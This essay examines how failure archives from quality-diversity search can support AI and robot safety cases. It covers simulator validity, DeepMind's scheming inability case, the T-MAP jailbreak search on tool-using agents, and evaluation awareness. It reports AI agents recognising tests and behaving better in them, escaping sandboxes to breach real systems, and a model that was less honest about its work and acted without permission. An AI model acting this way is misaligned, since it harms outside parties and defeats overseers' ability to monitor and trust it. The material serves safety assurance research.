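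Testing in a second simulator is cheaper than testing on a real track, and it can reveal failures that the first simulator misses. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping program that failed in the simulators Donkey and BeamNG but passed on the same road in Udacity. When the claim is that an agent has no failures, a failure in any simulator should count until someone explains it, because a majority vote would discard a failure that only the most realistic simulator could show. Agreement between simulators is good evidence that a result isn't a quirk of one of them, but they will all miss failures caused by glare if none of them models it.

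A developer can also try to bound the simulator's error and require the agent to pass by more than that bound. If the simulated altitude of the F-16 were never wrong by more than 10 feet, the flights from 2,400 feet would still pass, because the lowest flight Part-X found cleared the ground by 61.7 feet. The flights from 2,338.5 feet would fail, because one cleared the ground by less than an inch. Archives suit this method because they keep the narrowest margin found in each cell.

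The bound on the simulator's error has to come from real measurements, and it holds only for conditions like those measured. After Surrealist fitted the drone's obstacle, the simulated path was still up to 1.14 metres from the real one. If that were the largest possible error, a simulated clearance of 1.5 metres would guarantee only 36 centimetres in reality, but one flight past one container can't show that larger errors are impossible. For chatbots, there is no comparable distance to measure, and a score like the one that stopped at 0.50 in every search of GPT-5-Mini can't replace such a measurement.

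## How can an archive enter a safety case?

In a safety case, the nearly empty half of the robot arm's grid would be evidence, and the claim would be that the arm does not hit things in a user's kitchen. To connect the two, the developer needs an argument with five warrants: the axes cover the relevant hazards, the search had enough power, the simulator and the scorer are valid, she ran enough tests for the failure rate she can tolerate, and the version she tested is the version in use. Each warrant has its own defeater. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sorted the defeaters in six safety arguments into seven categories. Their sample is small, and many of their examples concern small drones, but several fit an archive closely.

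### Five warrants and what breaks them

**The axes cover the hazards.** The developer can support this with a hazard analysis done before the search, in which people who know kitchens list what the arm could hit and why. The warrant fails if a hazard depends on something the search never changed. Her grid has one bottle and one obstacle, so it omits a child's hand reaching across the table, and that omission is enough to defeat a claim about kitchens. Gohar and colleagues give the example of a drone whose wind limit is based on tests without turbulence. She can add the missing variable or narrow the claim to a table with one bottle and one obstacle.

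**The search had enough power.** If the search would have found nothing whatever the arm did, she is "arguing from ignorance", as Gohar and colleagues call it. Their example is concluding that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Planting failures for the search to find is the best answer, but it leaves doubt about whether the search would find collisions that nobody thought to plant.

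**The simulator and the scorer are valid.** An agent may pass in simulation but fail in reality, or the scoring rule may leave out something that matters, like a wind limit that ignores the age of the airframe. Replaying randomly chosen passes on a real arm tests both. This warrant also affects the previous one, because power measured in simulation covers only failures that the simulator can show. Suppose the simulator shows 88% of real failures, as in the small-car experiment by Stocco and colleagues. The power of a search that found 20 out of 20 planted failures then falls from 86% to about 76%. If a developer started with even odds that a failure exists, the chance that one remains after a clean result rises from 12% to about 20%.

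**The number of tests needed depends on the tolerated failure rate.** An arm that makes 50 grasps a day and collides in 1% of them hits something about every other day. To show with 95% confidence that it collides less than once a year, the developer needs about 55,000 passes on tests drawn from real use. The 20,000 scenarios in the archive don't count toward this total, because the search did not draw them from real use. Gohar and colleagues call relying on too little testing a hasty generalization, such as trusting a battery for an eight-minute flight after two one-minute flights.

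**The tested version is the one in use.** Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed one part of the arm's cost function and the arm stopped going to the wrong bottle. An equally small edit could bring a failure back. Conditions in the kitchen can change too, if the camera gets dirty or the user's hand becomes less steady. The developer can rerun the tests after every change and give the claim an expiry date.

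The argument needs all five warrants to hold. If the developer is 90% sure of each and her doubts are independent, she can be only 59% sure that they all hold. If no two warrants can fail together, the figure is 50%. An arm can be safe even if an argument for its safety fails, so the remaining 41% or 50% is not the probability that the arm is dangerous.

### The strongest claim that survives

When the developer cannot answer a defeater, she has to write it into the claim as a condition. If she does this for all five warrants, what remains is:

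*For this version, in this simulator, over these axes, a search of measured power found no failure of this kind in N tests.*

Once the numbers are filled in, an outsider can check every part of the claim by repeating the search. The claim also stays true if someone later finds a failure it doesn't cover, such as the arm hitting a child's hand when the claim never covered hands.

The bounded claim is durable, but it describes only what happened during a search. Buhl and colleagues argue that the objective of a safety case must concern an outcome, so the bounded claim can only be evidence for something else. The developer might use it to support a smaller claim, such as that the arm's planning does not steer it into a single stationary obstacle. Fontaine and Nikolaidis argued that the design of the program supports the same claim in a different way. To reach the objective that nobody gets hurt,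 she could add a motor too weak to injure anyone. The archive would then be one of three supports, so a flaw in it would not invalidate the whole case.

An archive with a few failures can be used in a similar way. The developer has to list each failure and explain either why it is tolerable or how she repaired it. After a repair, she has to establish the last warrant again.

### Known and unknown scenarios in car safety

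Car makers deal with a similar problem through ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It concerns harm from a system in which nothing has broken but the design cannot cope with a situation, such as low sun that blinds a working camera. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain how the standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system is safe in them:

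| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Verification concentrates on area 2, where engineers test known hazards and look for where the system starts to fail. Validation concentrates on area 3, the unknown hazards. The standard requires engineers to identify triggering conditions, which are the circumstances that expose a weakness, and to show that the residual risk is acceptable. When a search finds a failure, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful repair moves it to area 1.

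If the simulator is right, a pass moves a scenario from area 4 to area 1. It does not shrink area 3, because the scenario was never in it, so area 3 can be as large after 10,000 passes as it was before. The developer has to estimate the size of area 3 from the power of the search or from a random sample. The four areas also classify single scenarios, whereas one cell of an archive can hold scenarios from all four.

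### Edge cases for a robot in a circular room

Hodge and colleagues tried to find area 3 scenarios for a robot trained to navigate by reinforcement learning. The robot moves around a simulated circular room and has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. A language model writes layouts of up to ten movable obstacles and twenty tiles, and briefly describes what makes each layout difficult. A second language model criticises each layout, and the first model revises it.

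The robot then attempts the layout 50 times. If it succeeds at most 45 times, collides more than 24 times or reaches fewer than 75% of the tiles on average, the program asks for similar layouts. Otherwise the program asks for one that differs from a short list of recent layouts. This resembles a quality-diversity search, but it has no grid, so no empty cells show what it missed.

Hodge and colleagues compared the method with two kinds of random generation, using 512 layouts for each. The language models' layouts caused more failures and more collisions. They also covered less of the space, since most had the maximum number of tiles and obstacles, often in lines or arcs that blocked the way. One of the random methods found a very bad layout by chance. Hodge and colleagues recommend random generation for breadth and language models for difficult cases.

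In the worst layout, a dense cluster of obstacles surrounded the robot's starting point. The robot ran out of time in 15 of the 50 runs, visited a wrong tile in 7 and hit obstacles 89 times. In a similar layout, it hit them 144 times. The descriptions of both layouts include this cluster, so Hodge and colleagues could name it as a triggering condition.

They placed these results in an assurance argument drawn in goal structuring notation, a diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The top claim is that the robot demonstrably avoids collisions with infrastructure, and the requirement behind it is zero collisions. The smaller claims include that the tests cover the relevant scenarios and that engineers have found and recorded the robot's weaknesses. The layouts, scores, collision records and a hazard report are evidence for these claims.

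The same evidence refutes the top claim for the version Hodge and colleagues tested, which collided many times. They suggest training the robot further on the failing layouts or adding a monitor that intervenes during use. If a retrained robot then passed all 25,600 runs, those runs would still come from only 512 layouts. Even if those layouts were drawn at random from real use, the robot could still fail on up to 0.6% of layouts. This kind of evidence therefore can't show that the robot meets a requirement of zero collisions.

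They acknowledge that the method has no absolute measure of coverage and that a simulator differs from the open world. Some of the failures may also be less relevant than they look. Every obstacle had a size of 1 during training, but the test layouts had obstacles up to three times as large. The language model sometimes exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, and a failure in such a layout does not count against a claim about rooms with ten or fewer. It also sometimes made a difficult layout easier when the program prompted it for similar ones.

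### Inability arguments for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers rely on a different kind of argument for their most serious risks. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds, which they illustrate with a robber who does not steal a diamond. He may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm may say that the diamond is safe (deference).

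A clean jailbreak archive supports a trustworthiness argument, meaning an argument that the model won't write harmful replies even though it can. Clymer and colleagues describe two difficulties with such arguments. Users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did, and some dangerous inputs may be too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up in use. For an archive, the first difficulty is a defeater for the claim that the search was powerful enough, and the second is a defeater for the claim that enough tests were run.

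An inability argument tries to show that the system could not cause the harm even without any restrictions. It runs as follows:

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the strategies by which users or the AI system could cause the harm.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins. A system that cannot do them should be unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers train it on demonstrations of how to do them.
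4. The developers argue that this training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
5. They argue that the system will not acquire the ability while it is in use.
6. They argue that the red team is about as good as real attackers, or the system itself, at thinking of strategies.

This structure recovers some of the simplicity of the crane hook, because a system that cannot do an easy version of a task will probably fail at the hard one. For example, a system that cannot find a weakness in a login system when given all the relevant information is unlikely to break into a company's servers by itself. Clymer and colleagues use the term "margin of safety" for the distance between what the system can do and what would be dangerous. Jailbreak prompts can't be ranked by difficulty in this way, because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply with a disguised one.

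The training in the third step is also a more direct test than a search through prompts, but it can miss an ability if the demonstrations are too few, if the system can do the task in a way they don't show, or if a very advanced system resists the training. Clymer and colleagues rated the best inability arguments as strong but expected them to stop working as AI improves. They wrote that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

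### Google DeepMind's case and its reviewers

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scheming AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. According to the argument, a scheming model inside the company could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is the ability to know and use facts about its own circumstances. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

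*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review by six people that took about four person-months. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts. The team then independently worked out how the model could cause harm, searched every step of the case for defeaters, and built three counter-cases, which argue that the safety case does not establish its conclusion. To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked whether they would be more expected if a claim were true than if it were false. They answered with verbal grades rather than numerical likelihood ratios because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another.

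| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability | Weak support | Weak support |

A deployment decision needs the bottom row, which is weak in both columns. The reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In one, the model has to cover its tracks after a forbidden action, and in the other it has to word prohibited content so that a monitor misses it. A third test gave slight evidence the other way, since current models swayed people's decisions without detection in 35% to 56% of attempts.

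The reviewers counted the eleven situational-awareness tests as about three distinct tests. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved a broken tool and information in log files. If a model failed all eleven of eleven independently chosen kinds of task, it might still be capable of up to 24% of such tasks. If it were tested on only three kinds and failed them all, the limit would be 63%.

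The reviewers also objected to relying on behavioural tests alone, because these cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it but did not act on it. They add that, as in aviation, nobody knows how to demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion by testing a system from the outside. They would also expect formal analysis, experience in use, reasons for the design, and checks on the developer's own procedures. They note that results for one model version do not carry over to the next without controlled changes and repeated tests.

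Some of the reviewers' criticisms are weaker than others. To show that severe harm doesn't require great stealth, they cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence about how hard deliberate sabotage is. They count against DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, although Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The reviewers also applied the standards for a deployment decision, while admitting that they could not tell whether Google had used the case for one or published it as research. They consider the gaps typical of the field.

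DeepMind had already acknowledged many of the weaknesses. The reviewers credit it with these caveats, among others:

- The tests may be too hard or too specific, and it is unclear whether the stealth results carry over to sabotage of code or research.
- Poor results may reflect weak prompting and tools, deliberate underperformance or a model's awareness of the test, so they show only the minimum that the model can do.
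- The human results used for comparison are few and noisy.
- AI systems may act faster than people, get more opportunities to cause harm, and work under weaker oversight.

DeepMind nevertheless expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers infer that it accepted the remaining risks, and object that it neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its top claim before the review began and had the chance to comment on a draft.

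Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, extend the criticism to frontier AI safety cases in general, arguing that developers call a system safe because they found no problems at the time of deployment. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence. The criticism would clearly apply to a developer who offered only a clean archive. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers can explain why a wing holds, while nobody designs the individual behaviours of a neural network. Testing therefore has to provide more of the evidence for a language model than for an aircraft, so weaknesses in the tests are more serious.

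A company that builds on someone else's model also needs evidence about a component it did not develop. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its software, using DeepMind's case as a possible starting point. They conclude that such customers would benefit from safety cases for the model itself, which frontier developers do not currently provide. A bounded claim about an archive would suit that purpose, since customers could see which of the claim's conditions differ from their own.

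### Uses that need fewer warrants

A failure archive can reveal a hazard even if the search missed other failures or used scenarios unlike everyday use, because replaying a recorded failure quickly shows whether it is real.

A failure in the archive refutes a safety claim only if the failure is real, the scenario lies within the claim's scope, and the agent is the version the claim covers. Testers can check these conditions much more easily for one scenario than for thousands of passes.

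After engineers fix a failure, they can keep its scenario as a regression test and run it on every later version to check whether the fault has returned. An archive provides many such tests in different situations. Hodge and colleagues plan to train their robot on the failing layouts, then retest it on those and on new ones. The new layouts are essential because a robot can learn to get through one cluster of obstacles without learning to handle clusters in general.

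Comparing two versions of an agent on an old archive can be misleading. Suppose the old version fails on 200 elites and the new one fails on only 60 of them. The search chose those scenarios because the old version did badly in them, so the new version's failures may lie elsewhere. If results vary between runs, some of the 200 failures were also bad luck, so the developer should rerun the old version on the same scenarios. If it fails on only 100 this time, the improvement on them is from 100 to 60. She should then run a fresh search on each version with the same budget. For this comparison, the simulator only has to rank the versions correctly.

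An archive can also help decide what to monitor in use, even if it contains no failures, because its elites include the narrowest passes. If a car's brakes leave the least room at small gaps and high pedestrian speeds, the maker can record those situations on the road and examine them first. Hodge and colleagues found that the robot in the circular room cannot tell when obstacles have boxed it in. It either keeps trying until time runs out or pushes an obstacle aside, so a monitor that detects when the robot is stuck and stops it would be worth adding.

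If an agent can measure the descriptors before it acts, it can stop or call a person whenever it enters an empty cell, meaning one that no test reached. The developer can then limit the claim to tested cells instead of arguing about untested situations. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds after deployment and that regulators withdraw approval if new evidence contradicts it. A collision in a cell full of passes would be such evidence, and it would also be a reason to doubt the passes in other cells.

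## Does the argument hold for general and open-ended agents?

Nine numbers describe every scenario in the robot arm's two-bottle test, but no such list exists for an agent that runs on a general language model. The agent accepts whatever task a user types, chooses among its tools, and may work for hours and keep notes for the next session. A search can still generate tests for it, but nobody can say what share of the possible situations those tests cover. It is also impossible to draw uniformly from all the tasks people might give an assistant, so random tests that find no failures cannot put an upper limit on the size of the failing regions, as they could for the robot arm.

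### Sixty-four cells for an agent with tools

A developer can still choose axes. *T-MAP* (2026) describes a version of MAP-Elites for agents that use tools. The researchers connected GPT-5-Mini to five sets of tools in turn: a code runner, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. One axis of the archive lists eight kinds of harm, including leaked data, lost property and physical injury. The other lists eight attack styles, such as role play, a false claim of authority or a historical framing. A judge model grades each run 0 if the agent refused, 1 if its tool calls failed, 2 if it did part of the harmful task and 3 if it completed the task.

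The search works as follows:

1. An attacking model writes one prompt for each of the 64 cells, and the agent runs them all.
2. The search picks a parent from the cells where the agent did not refuse, and a target at random from all 64.
3. A model notes what helped the parent's attack and what held back the target's.
4. The attacking model writes a new prompt for the target cell. It uses these notes and a running record of which tool calls tend to succeed after which others.
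5. The agent runs the new prompt. The prompt takes over the cell if the judge gives it a higher grade, or prefers it at the same grade.

Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, this search can target a specific cell, because a cell is an instruction to the attacking model and no later step checks whether the prompt has the requested style. All 64 cells are also full from the first round, so 100% coverage doesn't show that the search was thorough.

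The table shows the share of cells in which the agent completed the harmful task. Each full search used 300 new prompts.

| Tools | One prompt per cell | Evolution without tool feedback | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code runner | 0.0% | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 0.0% | 28.1% | 64.1% |
| Gmail | 0.0% | 10.9% | 46.9% |
| Web browser | 1.6% | 3.1% | 37.5% |
| File system | 7.8% | 71.9% | 84.4% |
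| Average | 1.9% | 32.5% | 57.8% |

The middle column follows Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method by Samvelyan and colleagues that applied MAP-Elites to jailbreak prompts. It rewrites a successful prompt to fit another cell without analysing what the agent did with its tools.

A developer who stopped after one prompt per cell would have had three archives without a completed attack. With 64 passes, the usual statistics put the failure rate for such prompts below 4.6%, which may well be right for those prompts. The full search then succeeded in 47% to 64% of the cells in the same three environments. (When the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds, single prompts did complete an occasional attack there.)

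Munshi and colleagues also tested GPT-5-Mini, and found no failing cells in 15,000 queries. The two results don't contradict each other, since the harms, attackers and judges differ, and the releases may too. But they show that a clean archive for a chatbot is weak evidence about the safety of an agent that runs on the same model. Munshi and colleagues graded the model's written reply to a single prompt, but an agent can do many harmful things with tools without writing any harmful text.

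The archive also depends heavily on the attacking model. The researchers replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with four other attacking models and kept the same code-running agent. The share of completed attacks fell from 56.2% to between 18.8% and 32.8%. The researchers suggest that weaker models write worse attacks and that models with more safety training often refuse to write them. If attacking models keep getting safer, archives will contain fewer failures even if the agents under test have not improved.

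People graded 96 of the runs to check the judge. Their grades agreed well with the judge's (a correlation of 0.83), but 29.8% of the runs that people graded 3 got only a 2 from the judge. Being this strict about what counts as a failure suits a paper that reports attacks. A developer claiming that there are none would do better to count grades 1 and 2 as failures too, since an agent that tried to send the confidential file but got the address wrong has still failed.

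### What harm and attack style leave out

Both axes describe the request, not what the agent does. On average, the full search completed attacks in 37 of the 64 cells, but with at most 22 different sequences of tool calls, which means many cells contain the same actions under different wording. The researchers warn that archive coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity.

The tools are not an axis either. Five sets of tools allow 31 combinations, and the researchers tested eight: each set alone, two pairs and one group of three. Combinations matter because an agent can read a list of addresses in one program and write to them from another. In the three combined environments, 46% of the distinct sequences found by the full search crossed from one program to another, compared with 14% to 23% for the simpler searches. If a user connects a sixth program, there are 63 possible combinations.

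More importantly, every cell starts with a user who wants harm. An agent can also fail when the user wants no harm, for example because a web page contains hidden instructions or because the agent takes a shortcut that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures of the second kind. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. It paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. A failure-free archive of harmful requests would have been no evidence about these failures, because employees were asking for ordinary work.

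### Categories that the search invents

If a fixed list of harms is too short, the search could extend it. Rainbow Teaming and its tool-using successor keep their designers' categories and vary only the prompts within them. He and colleagues went further by rewarding an attacker for strategies not yet on a list, which grew as the attacker succeeded. Learned descriptors, such as AURORA's, are another way to do this, but their axes have no names.

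Categories invented during the search help uncover failures, because the search can find a type of harm that nobody had listed. But they make it harder to support a claim that an agent has no failures. A grid that grows on demand has no empty cells, so a reviewer has no gaps to ask about. And if the search derives its categories from successful attacks, as He and colleagues did, the list will be empty whether the agent resisted every attack or the search never worked.

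The developer can avoid this by labelling the failed attempts as well. She could then use the Good-Turing method to estimate the chance that the next attempt belongs to a new category. If 1,000 attempts fall into 200 categories, 50 of which came up once, that chance is about 5%. But the labels come from a language model, and one that draws finer distinctions might find 500 categories in the same log, 400 of which came up once. The estimate would then rise to 40%. Even a low estimate applies only to this attacker's next attempts.

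### How many hours of testing?

Counting tests gets harder when the agent works for a day at a time. Suppose that 299 independent one-hour runs pass. The upper limit on the failure rate is 1% per hour. If users leave the agent running for 24 hours and the hourly rate stays constant, up to

$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 21\%$$

of those runs could include a failure. To bring the limit for a whole day down to 1%, the developer needs 299 day-long runs, or 7,176 hours of the agent's work.

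Assuming a constant hourly failure rate is probably optimistic. OpenAI notes that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An agent may also be more likely to get around an obstacle the fifth time it meets it than the first, and a one-hour test ends before that point. The developer could start tests from states saved late in long runs, which costs less than starting each test from the beginning, but she can only save states that some run has reached.

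### One decision behind every pass

The formulas for passed tests assume that each test is a fresh chance for the agent to fail. An agent that recognises tests may behave differently in them, so many passed tests may include few real chances to fail. The ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, was a practical problem by 2026. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), discusses it and cites tests that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo concluded the evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning how far it does what its developers intend.

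A model can recognise a test and still behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how often models respected warnings in real use and in similar tests. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use, which surprised the company. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they got the rates wrong. For this one behaviour, a test would have overstated the risk. A developer can't assume the same for her agent, particularly for rare and serious failures, where she has almost no cases from real use to compare with the tests.

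Kaur explains why more tests may not help. Suppose an unsafe agent works out that it is being evaluated and adopts one policy for the whole evaluation, such as refusing everything suspicious. The agent's safety then affects the results only through that policy. By the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, the results cannot carry more information about the agent's safety than the policy does, however many tests are run.

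A small model shows the size of the effect. Let *d* be the probability that an unsafe agent recognises the evaluation and behaves well, and *p* its failure rate in each test when it does not. Assume that a safe agent never fails. If the agent makes a new judgement in each test, the likelihood ratio of *n* passes is

$$\Lambda_0 = \bigl(1-(1-d)\,p\bigr)^n$$

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If one judgement covers the whole evaluation, it is

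$$\Lambda_0 = d + (1-d)(1-p)^n$$

which never falls below *d*. The table starts from even odds that the agent is unsafe, with *d* at 50% and *p* at 1%.

| Tests passed | Chance the agent is unsafe, with a new judgement in each test | With one judgement for all tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 33% |
| 15,000 | practically 0% | 33% |

After a few hundred tests, further passes do little to lower the chance that the second agent is unsafe. If *d* were 90%, even an endless series of passes would lower that chance only from 50% to 47%.

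The cap also applies across different kinds of test. A safety case might cite a benchmark, a human red team and a clean archive as three pieces of evidence, but if the agent recognised all three as tests and treated them alike, they count as roughly one piece. The problem seems worse for archives, because one attacking model usually writes all the prompts in a shared style, so an agent that recognised one could probably recognise the rest. Kaur presents the argument as a likely limit and says that it does not prove how tight the limit is. The argument would not hold for an agent that sometimes slips or that judges each situation separately. A failure is still as informative as before, since an agent has little reason to fake one, although it might fake a lack of ability.

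### The agent that users get

A failure archive shows how the agent behaved at the time of the search. Bengio and colleagues write that results may depend substantially on a system's configuration, including its tools, memory and scaffolding (the software around the model that plans steps and passes messages). They want evaluation reports to record this configuration, along with how the testers provoked the behaviour and why the testers think it is relevant to real risk.

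Memory is the hardest of these to specify. Two users can start with the same agent and a month later have agents that behave differently because they have stored different notes. A developer can reset the memory before each test, but then she tests only the agent that new users have. She could instead sample stored notes from real use and include them in the scenario, but that adds another variable with no natural limit.

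Further training can make an agent less safe, so an earlier version's passes can be a poor guide to the next version. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came out. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, cites a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the newer model did worse on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or turned to outside services that might be unsafe.

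A safety claim based on a clean archive should list the changes that end it, such as new weights, new tools, a longer time limit, a new memory system, or a new kind of user. A fixed expiry date is less useful because the claim can lapse the same day if someone adds a tool. Suppose each such change has an independent 2% chance of introducing a failure of the kind the archive had tested for, and the developer makes one change a week. After a year, the chance that none of them has introduced such a failure is 0.98<sup>52</sup>, or about 35%.

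Tests become outdated even if the agent stays the same, because attackers learn new methods, and they become outdated faster when the agent improves. OpenAI reports that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Rerunning last year's archive on this year's model could therefore produce more passes because the model recognizes the tests, even if it is no safer.

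### Tests that reached real systems

Simulated evidence also assumes that the test stays inside the test environment. This is a safe assumption for a simulated robot arm, but it failed for several language-model agents in 2026. In July, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* also lists 19 instances, found by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks.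 That figure counts attempts and doesn't show how many reached a real system.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes another case, from September. A model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes.

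Such escapes weaken claims based on simulation. A scorer that looks only at events inside the environment can record a pass while the agent is attacking a server outside it. A developer therefore needs network logs for every run, and should count any contact with the outside as a failure even if the scorer records a pass. Agents that can get out may also be able to reach one another, in which case their runs are no longer independent tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents that should be isolated from them.

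Closing the environment more tightly makes a test less realistic. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, but many users will give their agents the internet, and an agent could infer from the missing connection that it is in a test. An open environment would be more realistic, but the agent could harm outsiders. Quality-diversity search makes this trade-off harder than an ordinary benchmark does, because it keeps the worst behaviour it finds and generates variations on it. If one scenario led an agent to probe the limits of its sandbox, and the scorer detected this, the search would produce more scenarios like it.

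### Replies that rescue the inference

**Narrowing the permitted uses** does the most to restore the original argument. Suppose a company offers an agent that can read one folder and draft emails, forgets everything between sessions and stops after 30 minutes. The tools, the memory and the time limit are then fixed, and testers can run the agent for as long as any user can. Only the text of the request and the contents of the folder can still vary. An archive covering those supports a claim about this product, but not about anything else that uses the same model. Ordinary software must enforce the limits by blocking other actions, because the agent could ignore a written instruction. Bengio and colleagues put least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, first among ten principles for managing such agents. These limits also take away generality, which is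 the main reason people want general agents.

Testers should run the search with those limits in place. *T-MAP* acknowledges that permission checks, user confirmation and similar safeguards in real products may stop many of the attacks that succeeded in its sandboxes. An archive built with the safeguards on describes the product, but makes it hard to tell whether the agent behaved well or the software stopped it. Keeping a second archive, built with the safeguards off, would settle that.

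**Repeated searches** deal with change, and they can be cheap. The full searches on GPT-5-Mini cost between $3.85 and $13.67 for each set of tools, about $30 for all five, so a developer could repeat them after every update. With Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a more expensive agent, one set of tools still cost only about $20 in fees. Human review of the results would probably cost more. Each round should use different attackers, since repeating the same search only catches failures that it missed by chance. Even with different attackers, repeated searches do little against an agent that adopts the same policy whenever it recognises a test.

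Bengio and colleagues write that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so assessments tend to underestimate worst-case risk. They add that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that established methods can't give high-confidence assurance about the worst case. They mention a competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Their conclusion is compatible with the upper limits that come from counting passes, because those limits concern how often an agent fails on a defined set of situations. A failure that occurs once in a million uses would satisfy most of them and could still be the worst case.

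Even if an agent can recognise tests, evidence from inside the model could help developers infer safety from passed tests. Developers can train small classifiers, often called probes, on a model's internal activity. If a probe could show which runs the agent had recognised as tests, the developer could set those aside and count only the rest as evidence. However, validating the probe requires examples in which the developer knows that the model recognised the test, and the probe may miss forms of recognition that those examples don't contain. Testers can also change the model. Bengio and colleagues mention tests on versions without trained refusals and on versions with slightly altered weights or internal activity, which give suppressed behaviour a better chance to appear. Nobody knows how strong this sort of evidence is in general. Kaur suggests that one could calculate a ceiling on the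 strength of such evidence, as for passed tests, but leaves the calculation for later work.

### Replies that replace it

Monitoring after release limits the damage if an agent is unsafe, but it is a weak defence of the archive because it does nothing to show that the agent is safe. OpenAI's monitoring uses probes that check every token the model produces, automated investigators that examine the agent's actions, and staff who are expected to pause an activity if they can't dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

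OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack with its new safeguards in place. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also replayed a small set of cases in which the long-running model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before and missed only low-severity ones. These results are encouraging, but, as with planted failures, the engineers already knew about the cases they replayed.

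Monitoring tests an agent on the distribution of real use, which an archive does not. If an agent completes 3,000 real sessions without a failure, and the monitor would have caught one, the rule of three puts the failure rate for such sessions below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But this evidence is available only after the first users have taken the risk. It is therefore useful for reversible mistakes, such as a wrongly edited document, but not for failures that must never happen.

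OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues more broadly that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes that this will grow into full safety cases, which it calls "an aspirational north star". It admits that these may be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

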